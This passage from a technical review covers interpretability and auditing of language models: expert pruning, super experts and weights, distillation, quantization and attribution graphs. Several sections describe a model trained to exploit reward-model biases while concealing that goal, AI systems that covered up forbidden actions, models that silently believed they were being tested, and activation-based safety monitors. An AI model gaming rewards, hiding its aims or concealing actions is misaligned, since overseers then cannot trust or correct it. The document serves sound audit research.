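(*g*₁*f*₁ + *g*₂*f*₂)² = (*g*₁*f*₁)² + (*g*₂*f*₂)² + 2*g*₁*f*₁*g*₂*f*₂

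where *g* is an expert's router weight and *f* is the size of its output. If each product is 1, deleting either expert alone gives 1, but deleting both gives 4. Scoring experts one at a time misses the last term.

Tseng and colleagues chose which experts to delete by minimizing this sum, including the terms for pairs. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting 40% of the experts this way lowered the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, only from 64.3 to 62.4, while the REAP method lowered it to 41.9. When half the experts were deleted, their method still scored higher than REAP on programming (48.0 to 28.5) but lower on general knowledge (29.8 to 50.2). The abilities that survive therefore depend heavily on which half of the experts remains.

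A pair term is large whenever the router often selects two experts for the same tokens and both produce large outputs, even if those outputs are unrelated, so a large term doesn't prove that the experts work together. Taking pairs into account usually preserved more of the models' abilities, especially when Tseng and colleagues removed 40% or more of the experts, which is better evidence that experts work together.

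### Removing three experts

Some mixture-of-experts models depend heavily on a few experts. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) skipped 3 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B whenever the router selected them. The model's score on a grade-school mathematics test fell from 90% to 42%. With step-by-step reasoning turned on, its score on a harder mathematics test fell from 88% to 1.4%, and it repeated itself until it reached its output limit. In DeepSeek-R1, skipping 10 of 15,677 experts reduced the average score on five difficult tests from 75.6% to 1.8%. Skipping the same number of random experts, even from the same layers, made almost no difference.

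These "super experts" are easy to find because their outputs contain far larger values than other experts' do. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest values from the three super experts were 744, 540 and 430, while no other expert exceeded 64. Su and colleagues found the same experts in the base model and the chat model, and on every kind of text they tried.

Super experts matter because they write huge values into the residual stream of a text's first token, and many attention heads in later layers then direct most of their attention to that token. When Su and colleagues skipped the super experts, attention to the first token fell by about 90%, which disrupted the processing of every later token.

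Super experts may also help explain why pruning by frequency does so much damage. An expert that matters mainly for the first token can look rarely used, and *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) reports that frequency-based pruning sometimes removes super experts. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because such pruning also removes experts important for a few kinds of text.

Removing a few super experts destroys nearly every output of these models, so nearly every output counts as localized under the definition used here. But this is as uninformative as Venkatesh's finding about first-layer attention heads, because the model depends on the same experts for almost everything it does.

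### Inside experts and across layers

A behaviour that depends on one expert may still be spread over many of its neurons, although Herbst and colleagues' single-neuron results suggest that it sometimes needs only a few. Developers also prune individual neurons within experts. *TENP* (2026) keeps the most important experts whole and deletes the least important neurons from the others, so the router can still use every expert. For an auditor, removing selected neurons instead of a whole expert also preserves more of the expert's unrelated functions.

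Causation can also be localized within each layer but diffuse across the model. Suppose the thirty components in model B are experts in thirty different layers. In each of those layers, one expert accounts for the layer's whole contribution, and routing statistics would show a clear specialist, but removing that expert hardly changes the margin.

Lasy and colleagues suggest studying the combination of experts that a token uses, or its path through the layers, instead of single experts. These may have clearer meanings, but a layer that selects 8 of 128 experts has about 1.4 trillion possible combinations. An auditor could therefore test only the ones that occur when the model produces the behaviour in question.

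## Models before and after distillation, quantization and pruning

Besides deleting experts, developers can reduce the compute or memory needed to run a model by rounding its weights to fewer bits, deleting parts of dense models, or training small student models on a large model's outputs. How these methods can affect causation depends on whether the model keeps learning during compression.

If a developer rounds or deletes weights after training and doesn't retrain the model, the remaining weights stay as they were. The surviving components may respond to the deletions, as they do after any ablation, but they can't learn new jobs. This kind of compression can turn model C into model A by deleting the backup, but not the reverse. Distillation, quantization-aware training and pruning followed by retraining could make either change, because training can move a job to another component, merge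 two jobs or build a copy.

### Teacher and student circuits

*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compares three teacher models with their distilled students. The main pair is GPT-2 small and DistilGPT-2, which has the same width and the same 12 heads per layer but 6 layers instead of 12. The task is to continue a series of numbers scattered through short phrases, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." The margin is the score of the correct next number minus the score of the last number in the prompt.

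To find each model's circuit, they went through the attention heads and feed-forward blocks layer by layer, first backwards from the output and then forwards. They replaced each component's output with its average over prompts with scrambled numbers, and kept the component only if the margin fell by at least 20%. They then tested the connections between components in a similar way. The resulting circuits are nearly sufficient, since they keep about 80% of the margin on their own. They are also necessary, since ablating them lowers the teacher's margin from 6.12 to −0.28 and the student's from 3.75 to −0.31.

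Haskins and Adams matched heads in the two models by what they attend to, and compared the damage from ablating each one. The logit figures below are those percentages multiplied by each model's margin:

| Job of the head | Teacher's loss | Student's loss | Teacher's loss in logits | Student's loss in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the numbers | 33% | 88% | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Moving them to the last token | 42% | 73% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
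| Finding the next number | 35% | 78% | 2.1 | 2.9 |

The student depends more on each head than the teacher does by either measure, but the difference is much smaller in logits. Part of the apparent concentration comes from the student's smaller margin, which less damage can erase.

The student also lacks some of the teacher's parts. One of its feed-forward blocks resembles two of the teacher's, so it may combine their functions. The student has no counterpart to another teacher block, which pushes the output slightly towards the wrong number. Haskins and Adams conclude that the student lacks backup heads too, but they infer this from its greater reliance on single heads. They did not test it by removing the main heads and searching for others that took over, the method Gong and colleagues used in GPT-2 small.

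The results for BERT and DistilBERT also mostly suggest that causation is more localized after distillation. Ablating the head that detects numbers reduced BERT's margin by 7% and eliminated DistilBERT's. Ablating one late feed-forward block had the opposite pattern, reducing BERT's margin by 77% and DistilBERT's by 5%. But neither model is good at this task. Their margins were only 1.17 and 0.49 logits, and on a larger set of prompts DistilBERT gave the wrong number a slightly higher logit on average, so percentages of its margin mean little.

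The third pair is more relevant to current models. Minitron-4B is Llama-3.1-8B with half of its 32 layers removed, then trained on 94 billion tokens to match the original's outputs. Eight components in Minitron each reduce the margin by at least 20% when ablated, compared with two in Llama. Those two are the first two feed-forward blocks. Ablating either one removes the whole margin in both models, and both blocks are probably needed to process any prompt. A small margin can't explain the other six components in Minitron, because its margin was larger than Llama's in this comparison (4.87 against 4.18).

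### Distillation or fewer layers?

Each of these students has half as many layers as its teacher, and therefore half as many heads and feed-forward blocks. If the total damage from ablating every component in turn stayed the same, the average per component would double simply because there are fewer of them. The last column below removes this effect by comparing the totals:

| Pair | Components | Average loss per component, teacher | Average loss per component, student | Student's total divided by teacher's |
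|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | 156 and 78 | 3.06% | 12.24% | 2.0 |
| BERT and DistilBERT | 156 and 78 | 6.26% | 16.89% | 1.3 |
| Llama 8B and Minitron 4B | 1,056 and 528 | 0.84% | 2.20% | 1.3 |

The students still appear more dependent on single components, but the evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. Doubling the teachers' averages makes their confidence intervals overlap with the students' in all three pairs. In Minitron, 12 components each reduced the margin by more than 10% when ablated, compared with 10 in the full Llama model. On a set of short factual questions, Minitron had 10 such components and Llama had 7. The share of important components was therefore 2.4 times as high in the student on the first task and nearly three times as high on the second, but the student had only two or three more of them.

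An auditor would still find the student easier to examine, because it has half as many components to test and the ones that matter have larger effects. It is less clear whether distillation is the reason. Haskins and Adams attribute the difference to the student's lower parameter count. Depth is another plausible cause, because repair comes from later layers and a shallow model has fewer of them. Separating these causes would require a control model of the student's size and shape, trained from scratch on ordinary text, which the study does not include.

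*What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) reports that DistilGPT-2 began as a copy of every other layer of GPT-2. In all three pairs of matched heads in the table of jobs, the two heads have the same number within their layers, which suggests that DistilGPT-2 inherited these heads instead of learning them from the teacher's outputs. Both DistilGPT-2 and Minitron are therefore partly experiments in deleting layers and retraining what is left.

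Faumi and Sumanathilaka examined two other tasks for which researchers have mapped GPT-2's circuits. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 chose the right name 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing between the two names. No head in DistilGPT-2 performed the function of GPT-2's name movers. DistilGPT-2 may favour the name that occurs more often, but this explanation is untested.

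On the other task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose a number above 32. DistilGPT-2 gave the acceptable years a total probability of 0.750, compared with 0.855 for GPT-2. An important comparison head in the teacher's layer 9 closely matches a head in the student's layer 4, with attention patterns that correlate at 0.945 on average. Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as active remapping. But Haskins and Adams matched the same two heads for finding the next number, so inheritance is a simpler explanation.

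Results on this second task also give no sign that causation is more concentrated in the student. Faumi and Sumanathilaka fed the models prompts with altered years and restored the original output of one early head at a time. Two heads that encode the starting year each recovered slightly less probability on the right years in the student than in the teacher. The recovered shares of each model's normal probability were nearly the same, at 38% and 34% in the student and 39% and 36% in the teacher. Restoring an output tests sufficiency rather than necessity, so removing one of these heads might still impair the student more than the teacher.

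A high overall similarity score can hide the loss of a whole circuit. Haskins and Adams propose an alignment score that pairs each component in the teacher with its most similar counterpart in the student and checks whether the two have similar influence on the task. GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 score 0.92 out of 1 on the indirect-object task, even though DistilGPT-2 can't do it. Most components have little influence on the task in either model, and the score counts pairs of these components as agreement. An auditor who has approved a teacher therefore can't approve its student based on such a score.

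### Students that keep their size

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, come closer to isolating distillation because they compare the same student before and after it. They taught Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to imitate an 8-billion-parameter teacher on two tasks. One was entity tracking, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the contents of one box. They measured the accuracy of the full student, and then its accuracy with every attention head outside a previously identified circuit set to its average:

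| Entity tracking | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1B before distillation | 68% | 65% |
| 1B after ordinary distillation | 75% | 66% |
| 3B before distillation | 72% | 70% |
| 3B after ordinary distillation | 78% | 71% |

Nearly all of the improvement depended on heads outside the circuit, so distillation at a fixed size did not concentrate this ability in the heads that already supported it. Distillation may have spread the ability more widely, but a few new heads may instead have supplied the improvement, since the researchers do not appear to have searched for a new circuit after ordinary distillation.

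Which parts of the student improve depends on the training method. Wadhwa and colleagues also trained only the student's circuit heads, about 11% of all heads in the 3B model, with an objective that favored representing inputs as the matching heads in the teacher do. Accuracy rose to 82% for the full 3B model and 79% for the circuit alone. A developer who wanted an auditable student could use a method like this, but only for abilities whose circuits someone has already found in the teacher.

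The largest student in these comparisons has 4 billion parameters. That is larger than K2-Horizon's smallest model, which learned from several teachers, but far smaller than the flagship models that developers distil from specialist models of the same size. The experiment with fixed-size Llama students is probably better evidence about those flagships, although it covers two narrow tasks and models hundreds of times smaller.

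### Two predictions about low precision

Rounding during training could make causation more diffuse or more localized. It acts as a kind of noise, and a network can reduce the effect of noise by averaging several copies of a computation. If the copies have independent errors of the same size, averaging four of them halves the error. By this argument, quantization-aware training should encourage redundancy, much as dropout does. But with fewer bits, each weight can store less, so copies take up a larger share of the model's capacity, and training might replace them with something more useful.

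Some evidence supports the first step of the noise argument, that training with noise can make a model tolerate rounding. *Know Your Limits* (2025) reports that injecting noise into a model's compressed embedding during training reduced the accuracy the model lost when the embedding was later rounded to 8 bits. This doesn't show that the model learned to tolerate rounding by making copies. It could instead have made its signals larger relative to the noise.

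A low-precision model might also be organized differently because it is harder to train. *WinQ* (2026) found that weights in quantization-aware training tend to get stuck near saddle points, where the loss is almost flat, and that this happens more at lower precision. If a 4-bit model has fewer backups than a 16-bit one, it could be because it has less room for them or because its training had progressed less. No published experiment appears to have counted backups in otherwise identical models trained with and without low precision, though several frontier developers now use low-precision training.

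### Neurons after rounding

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, studied models that were quantized after training. Quantizing at that stage can't build or remove copies, so the results don't test either prediction directly, but they show whether quantization changes which neurons matter.

They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's answers to yes-or-no questions, using a method based on gradients. A neuron counted as salient if its score exceeded 80% of the highest in its layer. They examined the first, middle and last layers, and counted every neuron that was salient for at least one question:

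| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Change from 16 to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 | +14% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,280 | 1,279 | 1,393 | +9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 | +5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 | −8% |
| Mistral-7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 | −25% |

Singh and Sajjad suggest that small models use more neurons to compensate for rounding, while larger ones lose some of their distributed representations. Llama-2-7B doesn't fit this pattern. Almost all of Mistral's decline comes from its first layer, where the count fell from 513 to 142, while the middle layer barely changed. The count is also a poor measure of spread. If each question depended on a different single neuron, the count would be high even though every answer was localized.

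The same study also counted pairs of neurons whose activity was highly correlated, as a sign of redundancy. In Phi-2, the number fell from 907,352 at 16 bits to 781,583 at 4 bits. In Llama-2-7B, it rose from 21,644 to 23,315. In both models the count changed more at 8 bits than at 4, which would be strange if lower precision caused the change. Correlated neurons also aren't necessarily backups for each other, so these results give no reason to expect rounding to make causation consistently more diffuse or more localized.

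### Features after rounding

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, looked at directions instead of neurons. The study took sparse autoencoders trained on full-precision Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and applied them unchanged to rounded versions of the same models. It then correlated each feature's activity before and after rounding on the same text. Features with a correlation above 0.9 were classed as surviving, those between 0.5 and 0.9 as degraded, and those below 0.5 as damaged.

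The table gives the results for Gemma alongside perplexity, a measure of the model's error in predicting text (lower is better):

| Compression | Change in perplexity | Features surviving | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 bits | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 bits | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 bits | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 bits | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |
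| Smallest 16% of weights removed | +6.1% | 38.6% | 61.2% | 0.2% |

At 7 bits, nearly a fifth of the active features degraded while perplexity improved. Diffuse causation could explain this. Suppose rounding gives each of the thirty components in model B an independent error of about 0.05 logits. Each component is then off by about half its normal contribution, but the errors partly cancel, so the margin of 3.0 is off by only about 0.27 (0.05 × √30) and the answer stays the same.

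Two details of the experiment weaken the result. Gemma may not have been working properly, because its perplexity before rounding was 459, or 46 when Duan gave it more context, while Faumi and Sumanathilaka measured 33 for the much smaller GPT-2 on similar text. An improvement from such a poor baseline means less. Duan also used one rounding scale for each row of weights. Deployed 4-bit models usually have a separate scale for each small group of weights, which reduces the error, so the 4-bit figures are probably too pessimistic for them.

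Duan didn't test whether the degraded features still worked. But even a harmless change in a feature's activity could make an auditor's detector less accurate if it was trained on the full-precision model. Features that are never strongly active are most at risk. In Gemma at 6 bits, 92% of the features in the top quarter by peak activity survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. Rare features were no more fragile than common ones of similar strength, which is encouraging for anyone looking for rare behaviours.

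Removing the smallest 16% to 18% of the weights damaged largely the same features as rounding the weights to 6 bits. In each model, at least 79% of the features that failed under either treatment failed under both. An auditor could therefore use a feature's strength in the original model to decide which detectors to retest after either kind of compression.

### Does longer training use up the slack?

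A model that keeps learning as it sees more text might fill its spare capacity and have less room for error. Two 2024 studies, by Kumar and colleagues and by Ouyang and colleagues, seemed to support this. They found that models trained on more tokens lose more accuracy when their weights are rounded, which would suggest that the very long training runs of current models leave little redundancy.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, attribute most of the effect to the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. They rounded checkpoints from several open training runs of up to 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage from 4-bit rounding rose early, then stayed fairly constant for about 10 trillion tokens. It rose sharply only when the developers began lowering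 the learning rate near the end.

They then trained a 160-million-parameter model on between 10 and 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate at the end of each run. Rounding the weights did similar damage however much text the model had been trained on. Averaging the weights of several related models produced a model that rounding damaged less than any of the originals. Since averaging adds no parameters, a model can evidently become more tolerant of rounding without gaining spare capacity.

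Sensitivity to rounding is therefore a poor measure of how much redundancy a model has. The learning rate could also affect how diffuse causation is, but Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues did not study circuits. Gupta and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they measured how other components responded to rounded heads and found that larger models pass on more of the damage.

### Single weights that a model cannot lose

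Some weights are too important to round carelessly. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of Llama-7B's roughly 7 billion weights to zero. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. Removing 7,000 of the model's other largest weights, including some larger than this one, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. They found one to six of these "super weights" in each model they list.

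In Llama-7B, the super weight is in the last matrix of an early feed-forward block. It multiplies an already large neuron activation and writes a huge value into one dimension of the residual stream, where it stays through all the later layers. Without the weight, the model gives far too much probability to common words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with 81% probability, while the damaged one's top prediction is "the". Restoring the huge value where it first appears recovers only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

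*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the collapse in five models. In OLMo-1B, perplexity rose more than 3,600-fold. Subramanian and colleagues also removed large weights from five other models with no measurable effect, and concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. This conclusion is premature because they chose those weights by size alone. Yu and colleagues had located super weights from spikes in activity, and had already noted that the super weight need not be the largest.

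Mixture-of-experts models may depend less on single weights. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) searched several of them for activity spikes and zeroed the weights responsible. Only Qwen3's mixture-of-experts model stopped writing coherent text. Its super weights are in the same three experts that Su and colleagues identified as super experts, so a few weights may account for much of those experts' importance.

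Causation in these models is as localized as possible by the definition used here. But finding a super weight is as uninformative as finding a super expert, because almost every answer depends on it. A super weight doesn't seem to store much specific knowledge either. When Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned only the largest weights in OLMo-1B, accuracy on science questions fell from 61% to about 25%, the level of guessing. Training an equal number of randomly chosen weights in the same matrices instead raised accuracy to 64%.

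Large weights also explain why simple rounding can be so harmful. When a group of weights shares one scale, the largest weight sets the step size. For example, if the largest is 7, the others lie between −0.4 and 0.4, and the 4-bit format allows whole steps from −8 to 7, then each step is 1 and every weight except the largest rounds to zero. Yu and colleagues avoid this by clipping the large weights before rounding and then restoring the super weight exactly. *Cherry on Top* likewise keeps a small set of influential parameters in high precision and rounds the rest more aggressively. Both methods protect the weights the whole model depends on and put most of the error into the rest, where any diffuse computation would be.

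### How much of a dense model can go

Pruning gives a rough measure of slack, meaning how much of a model someone can delete before its performance suffers. The answer depends heavily on the unit. Subramanian and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Jaiswal and colleagues that developers can remove 30% to 50% of a pretrained model's individual weights without retraining, provided they remove the smallest ones. Whole layers are much harder to spare. *PIP* (2025) chose the least critical layers of OPT-1.3B and deleted them:

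| Share removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 16.9 |
| 12.5% | 20.4 |
| 20.8% | 38.7 |
| 29.2% | 98.9 |

OPT's developers trained it with dropout, but ordinary dropout never removes a whole layer, so it did little to make the model work without one. Training that skips whole layers, as Baidu's does for ERNIE 5.0, should make a model much less dependent on any one layer.

Slack also depends on the task. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) used language models to turn texts into vectors for tasks such as search, instead of generating text. One model still performed reasonably well after losing 80% of its parameters, while a Qwen model got clearly worse after losing 30%. A model with a lot of slack for one use may therefore have very little for another, and the amount differs between model families even on the same tasks.

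None of these figures measures redundancy directly. A weight is redundant if another does the same job, but removing a weight can also have little effect on a test because the weight matters only for text the test doesn't include, or because it does almost nothing. In Duan's experiment, removing the smallest 16% of Gemma's weights raised perplexity by only 6%, but most features no longer closely matched their original activity. So those weights were affecting the computation, even though the model predicted text almost as well without them.

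To find out whether pruning had removed backups, an auditor could ablate the same components in the original and pruned models and compare the direct and total effects. If the direct effects are similar but the total effects are larger after pruning, the deleted parts had been compensating for the ablated ones. The test used to guide pruning also matters, because a developer who prunes by benchmark score protects only what the benchmark measures. Minitron's developers chose which layers to keep by accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of working out which of two things a sentence refers to. Removing a component that mattered only for refusing dangerous requests would not have lowered that score.

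## Circuit-level audits of large models

A full circuit-level audit has four steps:

1. Choose a behaviour and a way to measure it, such as the logit difference between an unwanted answer and an acceptable one.
2. Search for the components that might be responsible.
3. Ablate them to see whether the behaviour needs them, and ablate everything else to see whether they are enough.
4. Repeat the tests on new inputs, including unrelated tasks that the ablation should leave alone.

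Researchers have done all of this on small models and narrow tasks. The main example from a production model is Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which traced many behaviours but tested each on only a few prompts.

### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Haiku, which was Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time. Because single neurons often serve several unrelated functions, the method traces a replacement model with more interpretable parts.

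A network called a cross-layer transcoder replaces the feed-forward blocks. Each of its features reads one direction in the residual stream at one layer. If the reading passes a threshold, the feature becomes active and writes to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder is trained to reproduce the original blocks' outputs with few active features. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token, and its normalized reconstruction error is 21.7%.

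Errors of that size would build up from layer to layer. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add "error nodes", which supply exactly what the transcoder got wrong but have no interpretation. They also hold the attention patterns and the normalization scale at their original values. The input to each feature is then a plain sum, just as a logit is a sum of the components' terms. Feature *s* contributes

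*A* = *a*ₛ × *w*

to feature *t*, where *a*ₛ is the activity of *s* and *w* is the strength of the linear connection between the two. An attribution graph maps all these contributions, from the words of the prompt to the output.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. In one graph for an invented acronym, 236 nodes gave a completeness score of 0.87, 55 gave 0.70 and 27 gave 0.58. The researchers then group similar features by hand into "supernodes".

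In one example, Haiku adds "Austin" to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph has a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and on to features that promote "Austin". It also has a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, it answered "Sacramento". In more general tests of the method, graph-based estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. But when Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, the differences between the two grew considerably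 over later layers.

These interventions are good evidence of influence but weaker evidence of necessity. Lindsey and colleagues usually set features to a negative multiple of their normal activity, which does more than remove them. In model C, removing the main component leaves a margin of 2.1, which the backup supplies. If an auditor instead reverses the main component so that it writes −3.0, and the backup still supplies 2.1, the margin is −0.9 and the answer changes, making the component look necessary when it isn't. The method also keeps attention patterns fixed during interventions, so a backup head that works by attending to a different word cannot respond.

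### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Much of what the graphs leave unexplained involves attention. In one multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It does not explain how Haiku identified 1945 as correct, because that happens in the attention pattern, which the method takes as given.

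Almost every prompt also involved several mechanisms working in parallel. When Haiku outputs "basketball" as Michael Jordan's sport, one path depends on features for Jordan and another promotes sports in general because the prompt contains the word "sport". Ameisen and colleagues consider necessity too strict a test because a mechanism can matter even if the model would produce the same output without it. But necessity is still the right test for an auditor who wants to prevent the output.

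Haiku also has late features that make the word it is about to produce less likely, including one for "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate confidence but are unsure of their exact role. These features resemble the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found in smaller models, so a production model may well have the same kind of self-repair.

Several groups have since built their own versions of the method. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at five organizations report in a review that Gemma-2-2B uses both the "Texas" step and the shortcut. They also point out that each graph covers a single prompt. A graph can directly show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds numbers in general. An auditor therefore has to compare graphs for many prompts to complete the fourth step, and error nodes often block the trace before it reaches the important part.

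### A model with a hidden goal

The Haiku study comes closest to a safety audit when it examines a model that Anthropic deliberately trained to exploit biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The training also penalized mentions of these biases, so the model's answers did not reveal its aim.

Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represents the idea of such biases. It was active in all 100 short prompts formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but in only one of the same prompts without that formatting, so the hidden goal was evidently tied to the assistant role.

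Suppressing this and related features changed the model's behaviour. The model had an odd habit of following a requested poem with a second poem about the task, and the probability that it would start one fell from about 48% to 12%. After a question about law schools, the share of responses that went on to recommend calling the emergency services fell from 42% to 6%, and the share that urged the user to vote fell from 56% to 0%.

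A third habit, recommending chocolate in recipes, had more than one cause. When a user asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". The bias features supported this answer only weakly, less than features for things like herbs, which training had apparently connected directly to "chocolate". Reversing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so an auditor who relied on that test could easily conclude that the hidden goal explained the whole habit. The graph was more informative than the intervention because it showed both routes in the undisturbed model.

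The researchers knew which biases they were looking for, so their task was easier than a real audit. Lindsey and colleagues warn of a "very significant likelihood" that their method would miss the computation that matters for safety.

### From tracing circuits to reading states

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to fully understand how models work by breaking them into components, but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

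One reason is that a complete account has proved difficult. Another is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what it does write may catch fewer problems. A third is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why.

Lindsey reports more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

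*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these tools. One language model turns an activation vector into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. The two train together, so the description has to carry information about the vector. Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where it helped diagnose safety-relevant behaviours and revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

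Later work continues in this direction. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) present an improved "lens" that reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. According to the contents of Mowshowitz (2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*), Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Mythos 5.2 also has a section on white-box evidence, meaning evidence from inside the model.

Reading a state from a model's activations avoids much of the problem of diffuse causation. If thirty components each write a little of the belief "this is a test" into the residual stream, a good readout can detect the sum without identifying any of the components. But the auditor still needs interventions to learn which components to switch off, or whether the belief affected what the model did.

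### Whether circuits are stable and specific

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests the fourth step of an audit directly. It covers six tasks, including addition, the indirect-object task and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, it takes the top-scoring 10% of components as that example's circuit. The task's circuit is the set of components that appear in at least half of these example circuits.

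The study asks two questions about these circuits. A consistent circuit uses mostly the same components from one example to the next. A specific circuit matters more for its own task than for others, so ablating it should do more damage to that task than ablating another task's circuit would. The table gives the answers for two search methods, EAP-IG and RelP:

| | Heads and feed-forward blocks | Individual neurons |
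|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that is in the task's circuit (EAP-IG) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| The same (RelP) | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit (EAP-IG) | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| The same (RelP) | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of attention heads and feed-forward blocks are consistent but barely specific to a task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of these were feed-forward blocks. An auditor working at this level could therefore find a stable, necessary circuit for an unwanted behaviour and learn almost nothing about that behaviour.

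Neuron circuits, by contrast, are specific, but most of the neurons in each one change with the example. The 3.9% is less discouraging than it looks, because a circuit of 10% of the neurons in these models contains between 23,000 and 35,000, so around a thousand still recur in a typical example. Ablating the recurring neurons lowered accuracy more than ablating random neurons did, by about half of the model's original accuracy. On the indirect-object task, however, ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

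In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as those made of neurons and only slightly more consistent.

The search method also affects which circuit is found. For the same task, the component circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP had an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 would mean identical circuits. The circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so changing the method affected the result more than changing the task did. Some disagreement is expected, since Makou and colleagues found several valid circuits for one task, but an auditor should at least check that a conclusion holds under another method.

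### The dispute over the approach

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) compares interpretability research to a 2009 neuroscience study. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance findings.

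Méloux and colleagues point to similar results in AI, where several interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The researchers recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives. For an audit, this means also running the same search where there is nothing to find. Drori's nonsense task was such a control, and pruning still found a circuit for it.

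Google DeepMind's interpretability team objects on more practical grounds. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on specific safety problems and measure by experiment whether a method helps. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the same change, begins with Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested.

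Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, makes the strongest recent defence of the localized view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers misread the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main function. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, and little difference between dense and mixture-of-experts models. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how strictly one defines a single function.

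If he is right, auditors could study neurons directly and would not need a replacement model with a 21.7% error. But a neuron with a clear function is not necessarily a localized cause. Even if auditors understood all thirty components in model B, removing any one would still change almost nothing.

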